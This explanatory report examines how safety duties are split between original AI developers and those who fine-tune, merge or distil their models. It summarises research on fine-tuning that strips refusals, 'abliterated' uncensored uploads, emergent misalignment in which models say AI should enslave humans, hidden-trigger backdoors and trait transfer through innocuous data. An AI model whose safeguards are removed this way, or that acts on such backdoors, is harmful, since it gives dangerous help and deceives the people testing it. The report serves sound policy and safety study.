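# Dividing safety duties between the original developers of AI models and those who modify them

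## What it means to modify a released model, and who does it

Many organisations that train large AI models let other people change them. Some publish the whole model for anyone to download, while others keep it on their own servers and sell a service that lets customers train a private version. In both cases, the model people use may differ from the one its developer tested. It may comply with requests the original refused, or perform tasks the original could not. Governments, researchers and industry bodies have therefore proposed schemes for dividing safety duties (testing, protective measures, record-keeping, reporting) between the original developer and the modifier. The original developer trains a model and first makes it available, and the modifier changes a model someone else developed. Other names for the two include upstream and downstream developer, or model provider and model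 adapter.

### What there is to change

The models behind today's chatbots consist mainly of weights, also known as parameters, which are billions of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds to predict what comes next in a text. The developer sets these numbers through training, which involves running an enormous amount of text through the model and repeatedly adjusting each weight to make the predictions slightly better. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to decline some requests. These learned refusals are one kind of safeguard, meaning any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. They are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate module. Filters are another kind of safeguard. They are separate programs that check what goes into a model or comes out of it, and whoever runs the model can leave them off.

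*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) defines fine-tuning as further training after the main run, typically on a much smaller dataset and often to draw out particular capabilities. It changes the original weights, W, to W + ΔW. The modifier chooses the new data, but the training procedure computes ΔW from it, so a modifier can change behaviour that the data never covered without seeing any sign of it in the weights. Another form of fine-tuning, which takes less compute, leaves W frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that works alongside the original ones. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang) notes that fine-tuning can make a model safer or less safe, depending on intent and execution.

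Merging combines the weights of two or more models with the same internal layout, often fine-tuned versions of one ancestor, without any training. The simplest method is a weighted average, αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂. Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of another, called the teacher. It requires access only to those outputs, and the new model need not share any weights with the teacher. A model made by fine-tuning, merging or distillation is a derivative of the model or models it came from.

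Tool scaffolding is ordinary software around the model that passes it search results, lets it run code, or has several copies work on parts of one problem. It doesn't change the weights, but Williams and colleagues count people who build it as downstream developers too, since a model with good tools can do a lot more than the same model without them. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer digits so that the file fits on cheaper hardware. People who quantize a model mostly want a smaller version that behaves the same way, but hosts count the result as a derivative, which affects the figures below.

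### Downloaded weights and paid interfaces

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. After the download the file runs on the modifier's own or rented machines. The original developer gets no notice of what happens there and cannot recall the copy. Many open models run on fairly inexpensive hardware, Srikumar and colleagues point out, where possibly nobody is monitoring them. (They were writing for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that convenes companies, academics and civil-society groups.)

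Someone who modifies a released model can change every weight in it without knowing what the developer trained it on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a developer's paid interface, the developer keeps the weights. The customer uploads a file of examples. The developer's software screens the file, runs the training on the developer's machines, and gives the customer a private address to send requests to. The customer therefore cannot merge the weights, train them further elsewhere or remove the filters that the developer runs around the model. The developer can also watch the traffic and close the account. These controls have gaps. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers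 covertly trained GPT-4, through OpenAI's interface, to act on harmful instructions.

According to Williams and colleagues, a modifier who has the model's weights may be better equipped to find and fix the risks of its own change than one who works through an interface. Interface access, which leaves the original developer with the most control, can therefore leave the modifier least able to check its own work. This is awkward for any scheme that makes the modifier responsible for the checking.

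### The parties

There are usually five parties between a model's initial training and its end user, though Srikumar and colleagues describe a longer chain that also includes suppliers of data and computing power.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its training data, methods and test results; use of the model through its own interface, but not on other people's machines | Everything before release; afterwards, new versions and access to its interface |
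| Modifier | The weights or an interface to them, the developer's published documentation, its own new data | The weights directly, or whatever the interface permits; any scaffolding it adds |
| Host (a platform that stores models for download or runs them for users) | The files, their descriptions and download counts; requests and answers if it runs the model | Whether a model stays on the platform and who may fetch it, but not copies already out |
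| Application builder | How its own customers use the product, and their complaints | The choice of model, and the instructions, tools and filters around it |
| User | The answers | The questions |

When a model's weights are open, nobody in the table can see both how the original was made and how people use the derivative. Some organisations also fill more than one role. Meta, for example, trains the Llama models and runs a chatbot on them. A host that runs models for its visitors can monitor use much as an application builder can, and Srikumar and colleagues argue that this gives it similar means of governance. With closed models, a single company may fill every role except the user's, which makes it simpler to determine who is responsible for what but lets outsiders see little of the process.

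### How many derivatives, and of what

Hugging Face, whose website is the largest public host of AI models, listed 3,192,960 models on its *Models* page in late October 2026. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a count of 2,669,509 at the end of February. Both totals include original and modified models, which are hard to separate because so many uploads don't name the model they were built from.

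The best recent figure is for Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen had more than 170,000 derivatives by the start of December 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey. In the summer survey, quoted by Constellation Research, Qwen had 151,448 derivatives and Google's models had 82,506. Qwen was gaining 180 to 210 a day, a pace that fits the later figure. Alibaba itself claims more than 300,000, according to Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026). The difference may come partly from models on other hosts and partly from counting rules. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives under a narrow rule and more than 200,000 when it included every model tagged with the name.

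Many of these files differ little from the original model. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped family trees across 1.86 million models and closely described the tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct children, thirteen were quantizations and five were fine-tuned versions, and only two of those five had descendants of their own. Still, *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 7% of all downloads to models at least two rounds of modification away from an original. The latest modifier of such a model worked on another modifier's output, perhaps without any contact with the original developer.

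On Hugging Face, 1.5% of models account for 99.2% of downloads, and 85.6% of models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, another Chinese account of the summer survey. A regulator concerned with popular products would therefore have far fewer modifiers to deal with than the headline count suggests. This is less reassuring if the concern is a model that could help with a severe attack, because a single download may be enough.

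Public counts also leave out derivatives that their makers keep private and those behind paid interfaces. Williams and colleagues note that Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which lets customers modify them, had more than 18,000 customer organisations by late 2023. Some of these customers may not have fine-tuned a model.

Individuals, small groups and large companies all modify released models. Hugging Face reported in March that the share of downloads going to models from unaffiliated developers had grown from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, much of it from people who adapt, shrink and redistribute other people's models. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open releases of more than 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models, and that the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD had more new uploads that year than any other company, with over 200 each.

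The prominent open-weight models that modifiers could start from in late 2026 include Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 from China, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini from the United States. Qwen's *Collections* page already lists a successor, Qwen4. Such models match the scores of the best closed models two to five months later, according to 凤凰网. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 solved 69% of tasks, compared with 74% for the leading model. The gap was wider on a test of scientific work, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. A modifier who trains an open model on scientific tasks may therefore have considerable room to improve it.

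### Rules for one party, changes by another

Safety rules mostly bind original developers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation, and requires those whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate and secure them. Williams and colleagues think it is sensible to start with original developers, since they tend to have the money and the means to act. But later changes can undo the developer's safety work, as when fine-tuning removes refusals that the developer trained in. Modifiers can also teach a model things it could not do when the developer tested it. It is unclear who should deal with these changes, because the modifier may know too little about the underlying model to spot the danger, and the original developer cannot foresee every change that thousands of other people will make.

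How much this matters depends on the kind of change. The three cases below are hypothetical, as is the 70-billion-parameter open-weight model they all start from. Its developer trained it to refuse dangerous requests and tested it before release.

In Case A, a three-person team at a hospital fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of clinical text (a token is a word or a piece of one) to summarise patient notes, and runs it only inside the hospital. The summaries improve, but the model's refusals weaken, and nobody notices because the team measures only the summaries. The change is tiny when measured in the usual unit, the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation. Training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token, so the team used about 4.2 × 10¹⁹. If the original developer trained on 15 trillion tokens, it used 150,000 times as much. The nearest real counterpart in subject matter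 is Meditron, a version of Llama fine-tuned for medicine, which Srikumar and colleagues give as an example of a model adapter's work. They would class any harm here as reckless use, meaning misguided or uninformed use, and they want policy to treat it separately from deliberate misuse.

In Case B, one person deliberately removes a model's refusals and uploads the result to a public host, where anyone can download it. This person knows what has changed and does not want to repair it. Such models are not unusual. In late October 2026, four of the thirty models on the first page of Hugging Face's trending list had "uncensored" or "abliterated" in their names. "Abliterated" means that someone has edited out the model's refusals. All four derived from Qwen or DeepSeek models, and one was listed with 1.73 million downloads.

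In Case C, a ten-person company trains the model further on biology tasks, hoping to sell it to laboratories. The modified model is much better at biology than the original. The company has removed no safeguard and means no harm. Williams and colleagues have this sort of change in mind when they write that a legitimate improvement in capability can also help someone who wants to cause damage. Before release, the original developer had run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could materially help with severe harm such as a biological attack, and had correctly found little to worry about in the original model.

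## How a modification can raise risk

A modification can make a model more dangerous in two ways. It can weaken the safeguards, so that the model gives help it used to refuse, or it can add capability, so that the model's help is more useful to someone planning harm. Williams and colleagues separate these two changes and also ask whether the modifier meant to raise the risk, which gives four combinations. The three hypothetical cases cover three of them.

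| | Modifier did not intend the added risk | Modifier intended it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened safeguards | Case A: the hospital's note summariser | Case B: the upload with its refusals removed |
| Added capability | Case C: the biology model for laboratories | None of the three; for example, someone training a model to carry out cyberattacks |

The modifications in the table call for different duties because they make different tests out of date. In Case A, the hospital probably changed the model's knowledge of biology and hacking very little, so the original developer's dangerous-capability evaluation still describes the model. The developer's refusal tests no longer do, but the hospital could repeat them by putting the same requests to the old and new versions. In Case C, the capability evaluation is out of date. Repeating it requires specialist questions, which their owners often keep private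 because the questions themselves can be hazardous.

The modifier's intent determines whether imposing a duty on them would achieve anything. The hospital would presumably fix a problem it knew about. The person in Case B already knows, so they would learn nothing new from a required test.

Each of the two changes also makes the other more dangerous. Removing refusals adds little risk if the model has no dangerous knowledge to withhold, and added capability is more worrying once the refusals are gone. If the company in Case C released its weights, someone else could remove the refusals the next day.

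### Harmless data and lost refusals

The best-known demonstration that safeguards can weaken by accident is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), which tested two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that got a 5. The researchers then trained each model for one pass over ordinary datasets meant to make it more useful.

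| Model | Harmless dataset | Harmfulness rate before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

The starting rates differ for the same model because each dataset came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers kept for the test. A deliberate attack costing less than $0.20 raised the rate far more, from 1.8% to 88.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

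Training with larger weight updates, computed from smaller batches of data, generally made the loss of safety worse. Mixing 500 safety examples into the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate only to 19.7%, and 1,000 examples did no better. A modifier who finds the damage may therefore be unable to undo all of it by adding safety examples.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why later training can weaken safety training. Safety training seems to act mostly on the first few words of an answer and to depend on a small share of the weights, so later training can disrupt it while the rest of the model still works well. Fine-tuning data that resembles the original safety data may also override the safety training.

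Later experiments found even larger effects. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to weaken a model's safeguards. Even when the researchers chose the 100 examples that conflicted least with the model's safety training, more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded afterwards, including on models where none had succeeded before. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in models that take sound as input. Fine-tuning on selected harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%.

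These are laboratory results, and published derivatives look less alarming on average. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of two small models with the originals. For Llama-3.2-1B, the safety score fell by 4.9 points on average, but that includes the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, which nobody would expect to be safe. Without it, the average drop is about 3 points. One derivative lost 14 points and another gained 6. Derivatives of the other model, Qwen, showed no average fall in safety.

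This audit also has limits, because its main sample covers only models of one to two billion parameters, and Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented uploads, whose makers may be more careful than most. A Llama version labelled "abliterated" lost just 1.9 points, which suggests that either the removal of its refusals was incomplete or the score is insensitive in models this small. Still, the audit is a reason not to presume that every fine-tuned model is unsafe. Harmless training can ruin a model's refusals but often doesn't, so a modifier has to test the model to find out.

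### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Besides weakening a model's refusals, fine-tuning can make it misaligned on subjects unrelated to the new training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security holes. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, asserting for instance that AI should enslave humans, while the unmodified model gave none. When the newer GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way, it gave misaligned answers to about 50% of the questions.

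This is called emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour across unrelated ones. In control experiments, training on the same insecure code did not have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code, say for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up the intent the examples imply. They also compared the insecure-code models with models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The compliant models did not misbehave broadly, whereas the insecure-code models did, even though they still refused most harmful requests. A modifier who tested only whether a model refuses harmful requests could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

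This effect probably doesn't threaten the hospital in Case A if its clinical text is sound. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets known to cause the effect, and paired twelve of these with control datasets that had the same prompts but good answers. Training on the controls barely affected the models' alignment. But Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on bad medical advice, or on risky financial or sporting advice, produced misaligned answers at rates of up to 40%. A hospital that trained on erroneous notes might face more risk, although most of the datasets in this research are at least partly synthetic.

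How much fine-tuning worsens a model's behaviour depends heavily on the original model. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and expressed each change as a fraction of the largest possible increase, (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r and r′ are the rates before and after fine-tuning. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, this fraction ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Gemma and Qwen are the newest models in the group, which is encouraging. But Qwen3.8's near-zero result may come from its unusual architecture, since the fine-tuning method reached fewer of its components. The researchers also trained each combination only once.

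Some of the cause may lie in the original model. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the broad misbehaviour comes from a pattern of internal activity that exists before any fine-tuning. Suppressing the pattern during training cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and injecting it into an unmodified model produced rates of up to 45.4%. If that is right, the modifier's data brings out a disposition already present in the original developer's model, so it is hard to blame either party alone.

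Models distilled from a misaligned teacher can become misaligned themselves. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned teacher generated only sequences of numbers, and the researchers deleted those with bad associations, such as 666. Models trained on the remaining numbers could still become misaligned, even though a modifier who inspected that data would have found nothing wrong with it.

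### What a cheap enhancement is worth

Researchers need a common unit to compare gains in capability, because five points on a mathematics test and five on a biology test may mean different things. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed one called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C FLOP scores p on a test, and an enhancement raises the score to p*. If a model of the same family would have needed C′ FLOP of training to score p* without the enhancement, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

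One of their examples is Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train. On these tests, the fine-tuning therefore improved performance by more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It took roughly 0.1% as much compute as the original training.

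Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues reviewed were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and many were worth more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost under 1% of the original training compute. (Some enhancements, such as better prompts, needed no training at all, though they often made the model more expensive to run.)

In Case C, the original 70-billion-parameter model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. With a gain of 5, the company's version would do as well at biology as a model trained on about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modification took 1% of the original compute, the company would have used 6.3 × 10²² FLOP. A rule based only on the compute a modifier uses would therefore miss most of the improvement in biology.

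But the numbers are rough, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and worked from published scores, which often gave them only a lower bound. The gains also tend to be narrow. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 times on tests of instruction following, but no gain on many other language tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of scale, so the figures may not carry over to today's much larger models.

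More recent evidence consists of test scores, which can't be converted into compute without a series of comparable models trained at different scales. Much of it involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) compares a small open-weight security model before and after this stage. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 5.8 percentage points on one test of threat analysis, by 9.7 on another, and by 45.1 on HotpotQA, a general test that requires combining facts from several documents. It lowered the score on a test of security knowledge by 2.4 points. The baseline had already been fine-tuned for security, so these figures exclude the effect of that earlier step.

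Small teams can now modify models to perform near the frontier in at least one dangerous field. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a team of seven trained open-weight models further on cybersecurity, and that one of them ranked tenth on a public leaderboard for the field. It is less clear whether a ten-person company could do the same in biology, because success in the laboratory is harder to check automatically than success in security tasks.

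One modification may both add capability and weaken safeguards. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) compares small models trained to reason at length with ordinary chat models. Two of the reasoning models gave unsafe answers 54% to 58% of the time, compared with 6% to 22% for the ordinary models. A third reasoning model did about as well as the ordinary ones, although many of its answers were missing from the results. These are different models, not the same models before and after reasoning training, so the gap could have other causes.

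### Harm traced to a derivative

In 2025 Williams and colleagues found that verifiable cases of concrete harm from modified models were "surprisingly scarce". They thought this might be because it is hard to prove that a modification caused harm, and because journalists tend to focus on the misuse and seldom ask which model was involved or whether anyone had modified it. They considered deepfakes the most plausible examples, since modified image models make realistic ones easier to produce, but they could not show that particular deepfakes came from modified models.

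10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 3,471 original models uploaded to Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Others had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary hardware, so deleting an original has little effect on the copies. The number of new models rose from about 89 a month to about 338 after software appeared that automates the removal of safeguards.

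10a Labs also looked for programs that use such models and found 1,643 on the code-sharing site GitHub. It classed 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for things like fraud, hacking or writing malware. The rest were ambiguous and could have legitimate uses. The malicious programs are closer to evidence of harm than a count of uploads is, because somebody built them for a harmful purpose. But they don't show that anyone used them successfully, or that the same people would have failed with an unmodified model.

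AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are undoubtedly harmful, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF, 2026) found more of them in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the counts as 6,310 and 4,512. Modified open models are an obvious possible source, but the counts don't show which models made the images. The evidence has therefore improved only partly since 2025. There is plenty of evidence that people make derivatives for harmful purposes and that AI is used to do harm, but very little that connects a particular derivative to a particular victim. For the severe attacks that worry regulators most, the evidence is still limited to what models can do in tests.

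### What a modifier can notice

A modifier who tests for lost refusals can often find them. On Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, the number of Llama-2 answers with the worst rating rose from 1 (0.3%) to 53 (16.1%). The hospital in Case A would be unlikely to miss a change that large if it ran such a test, but it doesn't run one because it has no reason to think that training on patient notes would affect how the model responds to a request for malware.

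Small changes are harder to interpret. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) covers 150 fine-tuned versions of two models. Safety scores shifted, often substantially, when the researchers changed only the random starting point of training or how randomly the model chose its words. One test of one version can therefore lead a modifier to overestimate or underestimate its safety.

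A model can also score well because the test questions don't trigger its bad behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers changed the road trip in "I feel bored on a road trip" to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding data. Some of the hospital's test requests should therefore look like patient notes.

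A single overall score can also hide harmful changes. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on two of their thirteen datasets gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions researchers usually ask, although one dataset had made the models more discriminatory and the other had made them more deceptive.

Comparing a model with its original also does not reveal faults the two share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws. The original developer cannot make them adopt a later fix. A host or customer also cannot rely on a test if the modifier wants to deceive them. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret phrase.

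The company in Case C has the least evidence about its model's risk. It can't tell from the model's rising scores on biology tasks whether the model has also become useful to someone making a weapon, and the original developer's evaluation no longer applies.

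## How responsibility gets lost between developers

A test for weakened refusals only helps if somebody thinks it is their job to run it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers. The engineers readily agreed that AI systems could cause harm, but many thought that dealing with it was someone else's job, nearly always someone outside their own team. Widder and Nafus call this dislocated accountability. The supply chain in their title is the series of people and organisations that contribute data, software or models to a finished AI product.

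### What the engineers said

Widder and Nafus found their interviewees through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other interviewees. The group included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to firms with more than 100,000 workers, four researchers from three universities, and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men. Most interviews lasted about an hour and followed the conversation rather than a fixed questionnaire. They covered how others might misuse the interviewee's work and, in several cases, the ethics assessments that employers required before a release. The paper does not include the questions, so it is hard to judge how much their wording shaped the answers.

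The interviewees believed that developers have more control over harm when their tools have fewer possible uses. Those who made general tools therefore felt they had very little control. One compared himself to someone who builds pipe-making machines for a customer who uses them to make gun barrels, and he did not see how he could stop the harm. Another engineer had assembled translation demos from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because he hadn't built it, and he expected the next engineer to know about biased translations. He thought final responsibility lay with the client who put the service into use.

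If that were the whole pattern, the duties would at least end up with the last developer in the chain. But an engineer near that end also passed them on. He was a technical lead at a company that made virtual-reality software for defence clients, and he was glad that programme managers kept him away from the customers. (His company did vet those customers, which is more than the makers of general tools felt able to do.)

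Some of the engineers' reasons concerned their role. One did no ethics work because no working time was set aside for it, and a user-experience researcher left the ethics assessment to engineers although he was the one who talked to customers. Others lacked knowledge. A student building cancer-detection software could not judge the limits of his data because he did not know what the X-ray machine that produced it looked like. Others felt powerless. An open-source contributor said that nobody can control what people do with published code. One man knew all his current clients but doubted that he could keep track of 10,000.

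A few reasons concerned willingness rather than ability. One engineer worried that raising ethics with every customer would drive customers away. The engineer could already raise the subject but preferred not to, so better information or a clearer job description would not help much.

### Disowned or undone

When one developer disowns a duty, another may still perform it. The translation engineer expected a later engineer to deal with bias, and perhaps one did. Widder and Nafus did not follow a product from its first developer to its users, so for most of their examples they can't tell whether the work was missing from the finished product.

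There is some direct evidence of neglect. Besides the man who had no time for ethics, a contractor complained that he had to complete ethics tasks his temporary team had left undone. Another team had a contractor write its model card, a short document that describes a model's uses and limits. Both contractors did the work in the end, but they were temporary workers with little say over the product.

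Responsibility for privacy and some forms of bias was less likely to get lost. Nearly half the interviewees brought up privacy laws or similar rules, which gave them a shared vocabulary and a procedure to follow. But a procedure can leave out the larger problem. One researcher on military AI was concerned about measurable bias in weapons, but less about bias in whom his customers chose to target.

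Some engineers also had more control than the general talk of powerlessness suggests. One team removed parts of its software that made it too easy to turn a face detector into a system that recognises individuals. Anyone could still build such a system, but it took more work. On another team, an engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts, and the team then gave the project such low priority that the client left. Widder and Nafus conclude that developers should ask how much harder they can make a harmful use, instead of whether they fully control it.

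The interviews indicate that engineers at every stage have reasons, some of them good, for thinking that a duty belongs elsewhere, and that at least some of the work goes undone or falls to people with little authority. They cannot show how common this is, because the sample is small and was recruited partly through personal contacts. The preprint also dates from September 2022, before the large trade in modified language models. Later work has not filled the gap, since *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still describes the evidence on relationships between organisations in these chains as relatively underdeveloped.

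### Modularity

Widder and Nafus trace much of the problem to modularity, the practice of building a system from self-contained parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. Software engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. It lets one team repair or replace a part without understanding the rest, and a company divide the work among specialists. They argue that engineers who don't need to know what happens inside someone else's module come to feel that they don't need to know what customers do with the product, or who gets hurt by it, either.

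Modularity has advantages, including for accountability. Widder and Nafus cite studies in which modular software needed fewer repairs and was easier to fix, although splitting a program into too many small parts caused errors where the parts met. Clear boundaries also make it easier to find out who built the part that failed. A critic could fairly say that the engineers were defending a sensible division of labour, and that a supply chain would produce very little if everyone in it worried about everything.

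This defence is weaker for AI models than for ordinary software. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts Lego bricks, which keep their shape when joined, with the ingredients of a trained model, which mix like a blended soup. Different combinations of original model and new data could produce the same behaviour, so nobody can determine each party's contribution from the finished model alone. Engineers can therefore divide the work as if the parts were separate, but they can't trace the model's behaviour back to each part as they could if the parts stayed separate.

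For open-weight models, though, some traceability is recoverable, because anyone who has both the original and the derivative can put the same requests to each and see at which step a refusal disappeared. This doesn't show who was at fault, because the original developer's safety training may have been fragile, the modifier may have chosen data carelessly, or the training and the data may each have been harmless until combined.

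### Located accountability

The word "dislocated" plays on an idea from *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (Suchman, 2000). The anthropologist Lucy Suchman drew on twenty years inside a multinational company to describe how technology firms separate designers from users. In what she calls "design from nowhere", anonymous designers make products for anonymous users, and no one can say who is responsible for what follows. In "detached intimacy", designers are deeply involved with their own profession and employer but cut off from outsiders who might challenge their work.

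Suchman's alternative is located accountability. On this view, each developer sees the system from one position and knows only part of it, but must still answer for what they build from that position. Lack of control does not excuse them either, because Suchman considers a designer's full control over a technology illusory. She asks developers to see themselves as joining a network of working relationships in which they must keep asking how to proceed responsibly.

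Located accountability answers a common excuse about modified models. An original developer can't predict what thousands of modifiers will do, but it can know that fine-tuning often weakens refusals, and it could act on that. However, located accountability describes an attitude and doesn't allocate tasks. Two developers could both sincerely accept it and still each expect the other to run the refusal test. A regulator would also struggle to check whether someone had "proceeded responsibly".

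Widder and Nafus also offer three concrete remedies, which require progressively larger changes to how engineers work. The mildest leaves modularity in place. A manager decides who completes each part of the model card, and each company that changes the model adds what it knows before passing the card on. This would be easy to adopt because it doesn't challenge anyone's idea of their job. But people are unlikely to write down problems they can't discuss openly at work, and the people harmed by the product have no place in the process.

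A second approach strengthens the links between companies. Customers would routinely ask their suppliers difficult questions about a model, as buyers of physical goods often do, and contracts would hold suppliers to their answers. Employers would tell their engineers about incidents elsewhere, and licences could legally restrict harmful uses. Widder and Nafus accept that these measures would hinder misuse without preventing all of it.

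The most radical option is to give up modularity and build software for one setting, together with the people it will affect. One example is a patient-intake form that the researcher Mary Gray and her team developed with community health workers in North Carolina. The work took 19 months of weekly meetings and six months of biweekly ones.

It is hard to see how that last approach could work for a base model with more than 100,000 derivatives, even if it suits a single clinic. The middle approach looks more promising, but it can only strengthen a relationship that already exists between the developer and whoever modifies the model. A customer of a paid interface has a contract and an account, but someone who downloads weights may have only a licence and may be unknown to the developer.

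### A chain with nobody in charge

Long before fine-tuning, philosophers and lawyers described a related difficulty called the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computer systems in 1996, as one of four barriers to accountability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Moss and colleagues, 2022) later re-examined those barriers for machine learning. When all of those people work for one company, a partial solution is to hold the company accountable for what they do.

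Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this solution often fails when the people involved work for different companies. Each organisation keeps control of the component it supplies, and some may not know that the others exist. The participants can even change from one use of a product to the next, depending on where the data goes. As a result, typically no one actor has overall control. This matters because they treat accountability as a procedure in which an actor explains its conduct to a body such as a regulator or court and may face consequences, and that procedure achieves little if it starts with the wrong actor.

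A legal scholar reviewing on Jotwell goes further and says it may be impossible to identify even which combination of organisations caused a given output. Cobbe and colleagues are more careful. They allow that one organisation may sometimes be the right one to hold to account, and they stress that contributions are unequal. A few large cloud companies operate at many points in many chains, and their contracts reserve control over their services while disclaiming responsibility for the results. In such cases, the lack of an accountable party is partly the result of a powerful company's choices.

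Another problem is that each party can see only a short way along the chain, a limit Cobbe and colleagues call the accountability horizon. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with, but it usually knows little about anything further away. Even the organisations it knows may reveal little about how they built or use a system. *Position is Power* (2025) notes, for example, that several organisations may each add standing instructions to the same language model, and each can see only its own.

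This gives them a strong objection to rules based on risk assessment. Judging a system's risks requires knowing both how it was made and how people will use it. The original developer doesn't know how it will be used and its customer doesn't know how it was made, so in many cases nobody can do the assessment reliably. Making the customer responsible for how the system was made doesn't help. Cobbe and colleagues warned that, under the draft of the EU's AI Act, a customer who put a service to an unintended use could become responsible for training and testing requirements that it had no means of meeting, and might then just pretend to comply.

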